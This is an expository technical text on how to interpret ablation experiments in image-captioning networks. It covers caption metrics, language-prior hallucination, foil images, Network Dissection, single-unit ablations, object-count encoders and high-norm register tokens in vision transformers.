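Many language models draw each word at random according to its probability, so the same image can yield different captions even when the model is unchanged. Suppose an unaltered model names the dog in 80% of its captions for some image. If the experimenter keeps the image because the first caption named the dog, an ablation with no effect will still seem to remove the dog 20% of the time. Greedy decoding eliminates this randomness. Alternatively, the experimenter can draw many captions per condition and compare how often they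 name the dog, though with 20 captions the standard error of an 80% rate is still about 9 percentage points.

### How one early word changes the rest

A decoder chooses each word based partly on its own earlier words, so a small change near the start can reorganise the whole sentence. In an invented example, an unaltered network describes a picture of a dog and a cat on a couch. For the second word, "dog" has a probability of 0.45 and "couch" has 0.40. One ablation slightly lowers the probability of "dog", and "couch" takes its place. A second ablation removes the dog's image content.

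| Run | Caption | Word pairs shared with the intact caption | Probability of "dog" as second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | a dog lying on a couch next to a cat | 9 of 9 | 0.45 |
| First ablation | a couch with a dog and a cat on it | 3 of 9 | 0.38 |
| Second ablation | a pillow lying on a couch next to a cat | 7 of 9 | 0.02 |

The first ablated caption still mentions all three things but shares only three pairs of neighbouring words with the original and no three-word sequence. The second omits the dog but shares seven pairs. Word overlap therefore exaggerates the harm done by the first ablation and makes the second look milder.

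Rohrbach and colleagues measured this kind of knock-on effect in a real captioner by comparing its ordinary captions with those it produced when they blocked the names of objects absent from the image. The captions were identical up to the first hallucinated word, but after that the words differed 47.3% of the time.

Teacher forcing avoids the problem. The experimenter feeds the original caption into the altered network word by word, whatever words the network itself would now prefer, and reads off the probability of each next word. For word $w_t$ of the original caption, the loss is

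$$\Delta_t = \log p(w_t \mid I, w_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ablated}}(w_t \mid I, w_{<t}),$$

where $I$ is the image and $w_{<t}$ stands for the words before position $t$. For "dog" in the example, $\Delta$ is 0.17 under the first ablation and 3.1 under the second, which puts the two in the right order.

Holding the caption fixed, as in teacher forcing, can hide a loss of image content because the earlier words may reveal the object. After "a man walking his", a decoder can predict "dog" without any picture. Only the object's first mention is informative, since the decoder can repeat that word later without using the image. Probability can also shift from the original word to a synonym, so it is better to add up the probabilities of all the words that name the object. Teacher forcing works best together with free generation, because it measures only how much probability the altered network assigns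 to the original caption, and free generation is needed to see what the network would write instead.

### Scores for whole captions

Researchers usually judge captioners with scores that compare whole sentences. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed the score that many of the papers on captioning report. It reduces words to their stems and represents each sentence by its sequences of one to four words. A sequence has a high weight if it is frequent in the sentence and rare in the captions of other images. If $g^n(c)$ is the vector of weights for the $n$-word sequences of a caption $c$, and $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are human captions of the same image, then

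$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\, \lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

The final score averages this over $n = 1$ to $4$. A drop after an ablation means the captions have become less like what people write if the references are human captions, or that the wording has changed if the intact caption is the only reference, but in neither case does the drop identify the missing content.

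CIDEr can score a wrong caption above a correct one. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, Rohrbach and colleagues found that a caption placing her on a nonexistent bench scored 0.87, while one that left the bench out scored 0.54. The score is also very sensitive to length. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, report that LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.6, on a scale multiplied by 100, when prompted for brief descriptions, which were about 15 words long. With its default prompt, it wrote about 50 words and scored 0.3. An ablation that only makes a model wordier could therefore appear to ruin its captions.

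CLIPScore does without human captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, pass the image and the caption through CLIP, which represents them by vectors $v$ and $c$, and compute

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v), 0).$$

Caption length affects CLIPScore much less. The longer LLaVA-1.5 captions raised it slightly, from 0.785 to 0.813. But CLIPScore can fail to detect a single wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs, compared with 82.5% for CIDEr with one human reference and 90.6% with four. Many ablations aim to produce this kind of swap, and CLIPScore would miss roughly one in eight.

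When the captioner's own encoder is a CLIP model, as in LLaVA-1.5, the experimenter has to compute CLIPScore with a separate, unaltered copy. Even then, the scorer and the captioner may miss the same image content, because they had similar training.

A language model can also act as the judge, but *CapProbe* (2026) warns that such judges score inconsistently from one run to the next. The paper describes a more controlled alternative, in which the language model reads only the caption and answers multiple-choice questions with known answers. For example, when asked which animals are on the couch, the model should give the same answer for the intact caption and the first ablated one in the example, even though their wording differs.

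People also disagree about whether a caption is accurate. When Tanti had five people judge captions for 200 images, all five agreed on only 49% to 55% of the machine-written ones, depending on the captioner. An ablation study that relies on human judgment needs several judges who do not know which captions come from the altered network.

### Asking about the object directly

A yes/no question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" requires an answer about the dog, which a caption could leave out. The experimenter can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after the ablation. The answer may still differ from what the same network would write in a caption.

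Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* by having models fill a blank in a caption. In their example, the text "Some women are playing __ on the beach" suggests "volleyball" on its own, but the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The researchers selected cases where a model gave the same wrong word with and without the picture, then asked it about the picture. Four models correctly confirmed that the right item, here soccer, was present between 64% and 93% of the time.

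This is some evidence that the image content reached the decoder and the text overrode it. But some of the correct confirmations may reflect a bias toward answering "yes", because the same models correctly rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time. An ablation experiment should therefore ask about absent objects as well as present ones, since a model that always answers "yes" would score perfectly on present objects even if it received no image content. The experiment should count a loss only if the answers about present and absent objects become harder to tell apart.

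Fang and colleagues tested five models and found that even when a model answered every question about the picture correctly, including those whose correct answer was "no", it still filled the blank wrongly about 2% to 10% of the time. Accuracy was 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the text alone overwhelmingly favoured a wrong word, although some groups contained fewer than 100 examples.

### The language prior

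The language prior can make captions misleading in an ablation experiment. The decoder may name an object even though it no longer receives information about it, because the preceding words make that object's name likely. It may also omit an object it does receive information about, because another word fits the sentence better.

Rohrbach and colleagues studied the first error in unaltered captioners, where between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. One network described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A classifier given only the image predicted "bowl", "broccoli", "carrot" and "dining table", while a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Among several versions of one captioner, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions. Hallucinated objects also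 tended to appear late, on average at the sixth word of nine, when the decoder had more text to use.

The raw fall in a word's probability is a poor measure of lost image content because the prior from the preceding words can already make that word likely. Suppose an unaltered network gives "surfboard" a probability of 0.85 after "a man standing on a beach holding a", and an ablation lowers it to 0.62. If the probability is 0.60 when the network receives the same words with an unrelated picture, then the right picture adds only 0.25, and the ablation has removed 0.23 of that, or 92%. A late word with a strong prior can therefore lose nearly all its visual support and still appear in the caption.

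### Keeping the caption and swapping the image

The unrelated picture in this calculation is called a foil. In their wrong-image test, Tanti and colleagues fed captioners their own captions, first with the right image and then with the test image whose feature vector was furthest from it. In the later thesis, Tanti used human captions and a stricter rule for choosing foils. The foil's captions could not share any noun with the right image's captions, and Tanti chose the image with the most distant feature vector from those that qualified. This makes the foil less likely to show the same object as the right image.

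Tanti compared the two runs at two points in the network. One was the hidden state of an inject design or the joined vector of a merge design. The other was the set of probabilities for the next word. For these, one of the measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D\!\left(P \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} D\!\left(Q \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right),$$

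where $P$ and $Q$ are the word probabilities with the right image and the foil, and $D$ is the KL divergence. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

As in the earlier study, the foil's effect on the hidden state faded in the inject designs. The foil continued to change the merge design's joined vector strongly, even though about 46% of that vector comes from the words alone and is the same in both runs. The word probabilities, by contrast, changed in much the same way in all four designs, with peaks at the second and last words, which are mostly nouns. At the last noun, the probabilities diverged more in designs that supply the image at every step than in those that supply it once at the start, and this gap widened as the caption grew.

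A large change in a hidden vector therefore does not guarantee a large change in the words. Tanti tentatively suggests that the softmax turns all strongly negative scores into probabilities near zero, so differences among unlikely words disappear. The image's fading influence did not make the captions worse either. The design that uses the image as the initial hidden state had the smallest change in its hidden vector but produced the best captions. Most of the captions were short, and the earlier words may have been enough to predict the later ones.

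The effect of an ablation depends on a word's position in the caption as well as its meaning. Even if two ablations completely remove their objects, one that affects "dog" as the second word will probably have a larger effect than one that affects "frisbee" as the ninth. Scoring the same captions with a foil image gives a baseline for each position. This baseline is imperfect because the foil adds content of its own. A picture of a kitchen, for example, may make "surfboard" less likely than it would be from the text alone.

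### How much recent models write without seeing

The prior can supply image details even when a model receives no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested, since replaced by newer ones, confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. On six widely used benchmarks, four of the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without any images or video.

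The prompt's wording affected accuracy, which fell when the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A no-image control for an ablation should therefore leave the prompt unchanged, because an ablated network isn't told that anything is missing either.

The benchmark figures depend on how much the questions reveal about the images. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, wrote four versions of the questions for the same 540 images. They based the hardest version on the picture itself so that the text would reveal as little as possible. Without the images, the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored between 1% and 9% on this version. A request to describe an image is similar to these hard questions at first, since it says nothing about the content, but each word the model writes gives its language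 prior more context for predicting the rest.

A model that can write fluent descriptions without an image may still use an image when it has one. Fang and colleagues found that the text's influence was harder to observe in stronger models when the image plainly contradicted the text. A caption alone does not show whether the model used the image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the image. Even a perfect match is only indirect evidence that the model ignored the image, because the image and the text may each have been enough to produce the answer.

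### Masking pixels and ablating activations

Another way to remove an object is to cover it in the picture. This tests whether the network as a whole depends on those pixels. The encoder processes the altered picture, including the patch, and can infer the hidden object from its surroundings. An activation ablation uses the original picture and tests what a particular part of the network carries. The layers before that part have already processed the object and may have copied information about it elsewhere.

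Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, covered objects with grey boxes and had CLIP choose between a caption about the objects and one about the scene. The boxes reduced the preference for the object caption from 95.7% to 71.2% on one set of photographs, but raised it from 55.6% to 74.9% on another. Hiding a bed and a lamp also removes the evidence for "bedroom", which would explain the rise. A mask removes everything the covered pixels supported, so its effect on one caption may come from content that the experimenter did not mean to remove.

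*Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions* removed image regions after the encoder had processed the picture, rather than by masking pixels. One model had already turned regions of the picture into feature vectors, and a separate object detector had supplied a list of object labels. The researchers chose up to three objects typical of the scene, such as a surfboard for the sea, and replaced their vectors and labels with an empty placeholder. This changed 41% of object captions but only 13% of scene captions.

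Part of the object's content probably survived. The model that produced the vectors draws on a wide area of the image for each one, so the vectors of neighbouring regions may also describe the removed object. The labels came from a different model, so the researchers could match them to regions only approximately, and the matching covered 74% of the feature vectors. The gap between 41% and 13% is harder to interpret because the object captions came from the original model and the scene captions from a version with additional training. The scene captions are also short and formulaic ("the picture is taken in a house"), so they have fewer words that could change.

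A separate test suggests that the scene information survived ablation. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise scene type from the captioner's last-layer vectors. For the version that writes scene captions, the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.99 on intact inputs and 0.97 on ablated ones. The stable scene captions therefore need not be guesses from the language prior.

Covering an object's pixels and, separately, ablating its visual tokens can help explain why a caption changed. Suppose that covering a dog's pixels removes "dog" from the caption, but ablating the visual tokens at the dog's position does not. The network evidently needs the dog's pixels to produce the word, so the prior and the surroundings are not enough, and the encoder has probably passed the information through other tokens. If the word instead remains when the pixels are covered but disappears when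 the tokens are ablated, the encoder may be able to infer a dog from the surroundings, or the replacement values may have disturbed the decoder. Neo and colleagues also had to filter out objects that their model named without visual evidence, since ablating image content can't be expected to remove them.

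## What do the units of a convolutional encoder contribute to a caption?

A unit in a convolutional encoder is a whole feature map. In the last layers, many units respond to things people have words for, such as beds, snow or airplanes. If each object had its own unit, zeroing the dog unit would remove "dog" from the caption and leave the other words unchanged.

Researchers have tested this idea mostly in image classifiers, which usually supplied the encoders for LSTM captioners. Vision transformers feeding large language models, as in LLaVA-1.5, have since replaced the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet encoders and their recurrent decoders. The older networks are still useful for studying single units because only a few steps separate their last feature maps from the output.

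### Naming a unit

An experimenter who wants to ablate the dog unit first has to find it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe an automatic method. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. The method treats each unit as if its only job were to outline one of these concepts:

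1. Run every image $x$ through the network and record the map of unit $k$.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where the unit is above its threshold.
4. Compare this region with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$.
5. Name the unit after the concept that matches best, provided the score is above 0.04.

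The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one of them:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A cut-off of 0.04 sounds very low. In an invented example, the images have a million pixels in total, 20,000 of them show dogs, and a unit exceeds its threshold at 5,000. If 3,000 of those 5,000 pixels lie on dogs, the IoU is 3,000/22,000, or 0.14. If only 1,000 do, the IoU is 1,000/24,000, or about 0.042, and the unit still counts as a dog detector although four fifths of its strongest activity lies elsewhere.

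Even so, the match is far better than chance. Scattering the 5,000 pixels at random would put about 100 of them on dogs, for an IoU of 0.004. A perfect dog unit could score at most 0.25, because its marked region is only a quarter as large as the area the dogs cover. The strict threshold in step 2 keeps all scores low, especially for concepts that cover large areas.

People mostly accept the resulting labels. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, 71% of raters' votes approved the automatic labels, compared with 91% for labels written by people. Some disagreements were about the level of description. For example, the method labeled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". A unit that responds to something missing from Broden scores poorly, even if it responds consistently.

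### Why a name is only a correlation

Network Dissection involves neither changing a unit nor analyzing the layers that use its output, so a unit could match dogs closely even if the decoder gives it almost no weight. The label it assigns also describes only the top 0.5% of the unit's activity, while a captioner with a pooled encoder receives the average of the whole map, including the weaker activity below that threshold.

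A network can also work almost equally well when its units match far fewer recognizable concepts. In their dissection study, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new coordinate a mixture of all the old units. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it by applying $Q^\top$ first. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. When they retrained the later layers on the rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation.

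The result indicates that training tends to align concepts with single units, since random mixtures of units match fewer concepts. It also indicates that good performance is not evidence of this alignment, so an experimenter cannot assume that the concept of interest has its own unit.

The training task also affects what the units represent. Networks trained to recognise places had more object detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, probably because recognising a place involves noticing many different objects. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors. When Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 encoder from scratch together with an LSTM on COCO captions, many object detectors appeared in its last convolutional layer, so training on captions alone can produce such units.

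Further training can change what a unit responds to. In an AlexNet trained first on objects and then on places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. Among the others, one unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls. If a captioner's training has adjusted its encoder, the unit labels from the original classifier may no longer apply.

### Does ablating a selective unit do more damage?

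To find out whether a unit's apparent meaning matters to the network, researchers have to change the unit. Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units that respond most strongly to a single class are the ones a classifier needs most. They measured a unit's selectivity by

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the other classes. A value of 1 means that the unit is active for one class only. A value of 0 means that its average activation is the same for all classes.

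Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the classifier's loss rose over all test images. They had compared zeroing units with setting them to the mean. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as fur or wheels.

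Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy for each class separately. Their AlexNet sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Zeroing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Zeroing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

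The small and large effects are compatible because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. An average fall of 0.2 points across 365 classes is a total of about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms alone account for 38 of them. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when ablated individually, reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but none changed overall accuracy by as much as one point. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units mattered for most classes, others for particular classes and some for none.

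The largest drop among 365 classes could look large even if the ablated unit had no special role, because some class has to be affected most. As a control, Zhou and colleagues (2018) rotated the activations at random, zeroed one of the resulting coordinates and rotated back. Removing a random direction caused smaller worst-class drops than removing a real unit, so the damage to particular classes reflects how training had arranged the units.

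Removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy but more to accuracy on the worst-hit class. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues' measurements but undermines the suggestion that selective units are unimportant.

Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because with only ten classes, a 23-point drop in one would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to detect. Another likely factor is batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and found that it made units less selective. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, single units also became less important to particular classes. ResNet encoders also use batch normalisation, so a single unit in a ResNet captioner may matter less than the bed and waterfall examples from AlexNet suggest.

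### From one unit to twenty

Removing several units at once is more informative when more than one of them carries the same content. Zhou and colleagues chose the units one at a time, each time adding the unit whose removal further lowered accuracy on a given class the most. Averaged over classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the target class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

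In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each kind of place, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much zeroing each one hurt recognition of that place on the training images. They then tested groups of units on new images, so that units that looked important only by chance would not inflate the result.

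They scored each class as a two-way choice between that class and all others, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important units for ski resorts lowered this score from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for groups of 20 units.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
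| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units are close to necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The same pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units left an average score of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered the average by only 3.6 points.

The units' labels fit their effects. Bau and colleagues assigned the labels using a version of Network Dissection with a top-1% threshold, in which a trained segmentation network, rather than people, outlines the concepts. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, each of which could also help to recognise other places. Units important to many classes tended to match a concept more closely than units important to one class or none.

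This result is limited evidence that a unit's label predicts its effect, because the researchers picked units by their effect on ski resorts and then looked up the labels. Someone who wants to remove trees from a caption would start from the label. Bau and colleagues did this with a network that generates pictures of churches. When they zeroed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area of trees in the pictures fell by 53.3%, while other objects such as buildings remained. Units chosen by their labels therefore had the expected effect, although it was only partial.

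A unit's concept label can also help predict the effect of removing the unit from a classifier. In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model that used how well a unit matched each concept to predict which class would be hurt most by removing the unit. The model was right for 38.7% of units in two networks it was not trained on, far above chance with 365 classes.

### What changes when the output is a sentence

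A classifier has to choose only one label, while a caption such as "two people on skis next to a snowy forest" needs a number, an activity and several objects. Twenty units were nearly enough to separate ski resorts from other scenes, but their 2.1% accuracy on all 365 classes suggests they could support little else.

Average caption scores, like overall accuracy, can hide the effect of a unit. Suppose that beds appear in 3% of the test images and that ablating a bed unit halves CIDEr on only those images. If the original score was 0.74 for every group of images, the average would fall only to about 0.73. An experimenter who reported only the average would probably conclude that the unit does nothing. Counting how often captions of bedrooms still mention a bed would reveal the loss.

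Yip's MIT master's thesis, *Understanding what a captioning network doesn't know* (2019), applied the dissection framework to captioning. Antonio Torralba, one of the developers of Network Dissection, supervised the thesis. To study the image encodings produced by standard classification networks, Yip perturbed the activations of hidden units in an encoder–decoder network and used the generated captions to observe how the encoding had changed.

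In a second set of experiments, Yip inserted small pictures of single concepts into other images and captioned the results. The captions showed correlations between words with dissimilar meanings, which Yip attributes to training. As a hypothetical example, a captioner might start to mention a plate when someone pastes a small fork into a street scene, because forks and plates often appeared together in its training images.

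These correlations make it harder to interpret the ablation of a unit. If zeroing one unit removes both "fork" and "plate" from the caption, the unit may respond to both objects, or it may respond only to forks while the rest of the network adds "plate" whenever it detects a fork. The pasted picture passes through the whole network, so the change in the caption does not show whether the encoder or the decoder learned the association.

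### How much does the decoder need to know about the image?

Another approach replaces the entire vector that the encoder sends to the decoder, rather than altering individual units. *Object Counts! Bringing Explicit Detections Back into Image Captioning* (Wang, Madhyastha and Specia, 2018) represents each image by 80 counts, one for each kind of object that people have marked in COCO, such as person, dog or cup. An LSTM that started from these counts reached a CIDEr score of 0.807, compared with 0.749 for one that started from the 2,048-number summary vector of ResNet-152.

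The comparison favours the counts because they came from human annotations. With counts from an automatic object detector, the score was 0.752, about the same as for ResNet, a standard encoder, even though the counts include no colours, actions or positions.

Recording only whether each kind of object was present, instead of how many there were, lowered the score from 0.807 to 0.751. Adding to the counts the size of the largest object of each kind and the distance from the image's centre to the nearest one raised the score to 0.849. Information beyond the counts can therefore improve captions, but this result does not establish that the ResNet vector contains that information.

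Madhyastha and colleagues made a broader comparison with the same type of captioner. They kept the decoder's design fixed and changed only the image representation.

| What the decoder received | Numbers per image | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 300 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-152's probabilities for 1,000 object classes | 1,000 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-152's summary vector | 2,048 | 0.74 |
| The 80 principal components of that vector | 80 | 0.75 |
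| Human-annotated object counts | 80 | 0.81 |
| The same counts, coded with random vectors | 120 | 0.80 |

The random values contain no information about the image, so the first row shows what the language prior can achieve alone. The prior does much better on some other metrics than on CIDEr. On BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, random values scored 0.48 and the ResNet vector 0.66. Words such as "a", "man" and "on" fit many pictures and so raise BLEU-1, while CIDEr gives common phrases little weight.

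In the last row, each kind of object $o$ has its own fixed random vector $\phi_o$ of 120 numbers. If $f_o$ is the number of such objects in the image, the decoder receives

$$y = \sum_o f_o\, \phi_o.$$

Madhyastha and colleagues regard the score of 0.80 as evidence that captioners can separate structure from noise. A simpler explanation is that the code contains no noise. Eighty random vectors in 120 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a matrix can recover every count exactly from $y$. The captioner first multiplies its input by a trained matrix, which can learn this decoding.

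In the random code, every object in the image contributes to all 120 coordinates of $y$, so no coordinate stands for dogs or cups. Zeroing one would slightly disturb the decoder's estimates of many counts without cleanly removing "dog". Yet the intact captioner performs almost as well as one that receives the plain counts. As with the rotated AlexNet units, one cannot tell from the quality of the output whether individual activations correspond to separate concepts.

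### Removing one kind of object from the counts

In a list of object counts, each number has a known meaning, so removing one is the closest thing to ablating a unit that perfectly detects one kind of object. Wang and colleagues removed each of the 80 kinds of object in turn and measured the change in CIDEr. The score fell most when they removed trains, sandwiches, people or spoons, and did not fall when they removed surfboards, carrots or books.

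How often an object appears in the images did not explain these differences. Bears are rare, but removing them caused a large drop, while the much more common chairs and dining tables mattered less. The rank correlation between a category's frequency and its effect was 0.137 and not statistically significant. Effects correlated slightly better with how often people mention an object when it is present (0.227, $p = 0.043$), but this relationship is still weak. Spoons are an obvious exception, since captions seldom mention them.

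Other objects can lead the captioner to mention a person even without the count of people. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the image contained a person, a tie, a television, a laptop and a chair, and the captioner still described a man standing in front of a laptop. For an image with a person, a car, a truck and a surfboard, it described a man standing on a surfboard in the water. When the only other object was a clock, the caption described a clock tower and did not mention a person. The researchers attribute this to training images that show clocks without people.

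### Retrained decoders and fixed decoders

The captioners in these comparisons were trained separately for each type of input. Even removing a single category left a vector of 79 numbers, which does not fit a decoder built for 80 and so implies new training. A decoder trained without a count of people can learn that ties and laptops usually mean someone is there. A decoder trained on all 80 counts is less likely to learn this, so it might describe an empty office if an experimenter set the count of people to zero.

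For example, two encoder units might both represent the number of dogs in an image, while a trained decoder uses only the first.

| Change | Same decoder | Decoder retrained after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first unit | "dog" disappears | "dog" remains |
| Remove the second unit | "dog" remains | "dog" remains |
| Remove both | "dog" disappears | "dog" disappears |

The high scores for object counts and for 80 principal components therefore show what could be enough for good captions, but they don't show what the original ResNet captioner relied on.

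The compression experiment would be simple to repeat with a fixed decoder. The experimenter would compress the ResNet vector to its 80 principal components, expand it back to 2,048 numbers and give it to the decoder trained on the original vectors. Unchanged captions would show that this decoder does not need the discarded information, while worse captions would show that it depends on details a retrained decoder can do without.

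Wang et al. and Madhyastha et al. interpret their results as a sign that captioners match a new image to similar training images and write a caption like theirs. In *The role of image representations in vision to language tasks*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) likewise argue that captioners learn a space shared by images and meanings and generate captions from it.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues compared the captions their model wrote for test images with those it wrote for the nearest training images. For 2,301 of the 5,000 test images, at least five training images had exactly the same counts. Greedy decoding always produces identical captions from identical inputs, so these captions were guaranteed to match. For the remaining images, the agreement was lower but still high, with a CIDEr score of 4.3 out of 10, or 5.6 when neighbours were chosen after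 the captioner's first trained layer. But any captioner that treats similar inputs similarly would produce some agreement.

The matching explanation also fits the ResNet captioner's results on a second data set. Its CIDEr score fell from 0.74 on COCO to 0.29 on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, although only 8.6% of the words in the Flickr30k test set were missing from the captioner's training vocabulary. The Flickr30k images have fewer close neighbours in the training set. However, Flickr30k captions are also longer and more detailed, which would lower the score of any model that had learned COCO's style.

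### Removing the object and watching the unit

Ablating a unit tests what depends on it, but testing whether the labelled object activates the unit requires changing the image. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) selected strongly labelled units in a ResNet-50, prompted an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs that activated each unit, and measured the unit again. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. Removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of another unit.

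This goes beyond the overlap that Network Dissection measures, because the rest of the scene stays roughly the same. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the picture. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which could itself lower the activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the edited images by hand. Even a clean edit leaves some doubt about the name, since removing a volcano may also remove the smoke above it.

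The labels in this study came from a search that can go beyond a fixed list of concepts. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another concept, usually ten times. For one unit, the best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72), and the search then found "weightlifting" (1.46). On average, a quarter of the units got a label from outside the starting vocabulary.

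A label can fit a unit's strongest responses but describe the rest of its activity poorly. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each unit's activation on ordinary images with a separate model's estimate of how well each image fits the label. The average correlation was about 0.05 for their method and lower for the three older methods they tested. Errors in the estimates may partly explain these low correlations, but a unit called "volcano" clearly does not just measure how much an image looks like a volcano. Zeroing it could therefore also affect captions of images without volcanoes.

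The method also produces labels for two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. In both, images generated from a unit's label activated that unit more than control images did about 94% of the time, close to the 93% to 97% for the ResNets. CLIP-Dissect, an older labelling method, reached 87% to 90% on the ResNets but only 74% to 76% on the transformers. These labels describe units with one activation per image, as in a pooled convolutional encoder. The decoder in LLaVA-1.5 instead receives 576 visual tokens, so the same coordinate can have a different value in each.

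## Is an object's information held at the object's position in the image?

To remove a dog from LLaVA-1.5's caption by ablating visual tokens, a researcher has to choose which tokens to replace. The encoder's attention layers may have moved information about the dog to other tokens, so replacing the obvious ones, those over the dog, may not remove it from the caption.

There are three main hypotheses about where an object's information ends up. It may stay in the tokens over the object, in which case replacing those tokens should remove the object's name from the caption. It may collect in a few unusual background tokens that summarise the whole picture, in which case replacing those should remove the name instead. Or it may spread thinly over many tokens, in which case replacing any small group of them should have little effect.

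### Background tokens that summarise the picture

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, described the unusual tokens in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels. These tokens have large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most output vectors had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. The high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, usually on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, had them too.

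Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers recovered an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens were better for identifying the subject of the whole picture. On a set of aircraft photographs, classifiers were 79.1% accurate with one high-norm token and 17.1% accurate with one ordinary token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, at 69.0% to 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large encoders reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store and process global information. When they trained encoders with registers, the extra vectors described earlier, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

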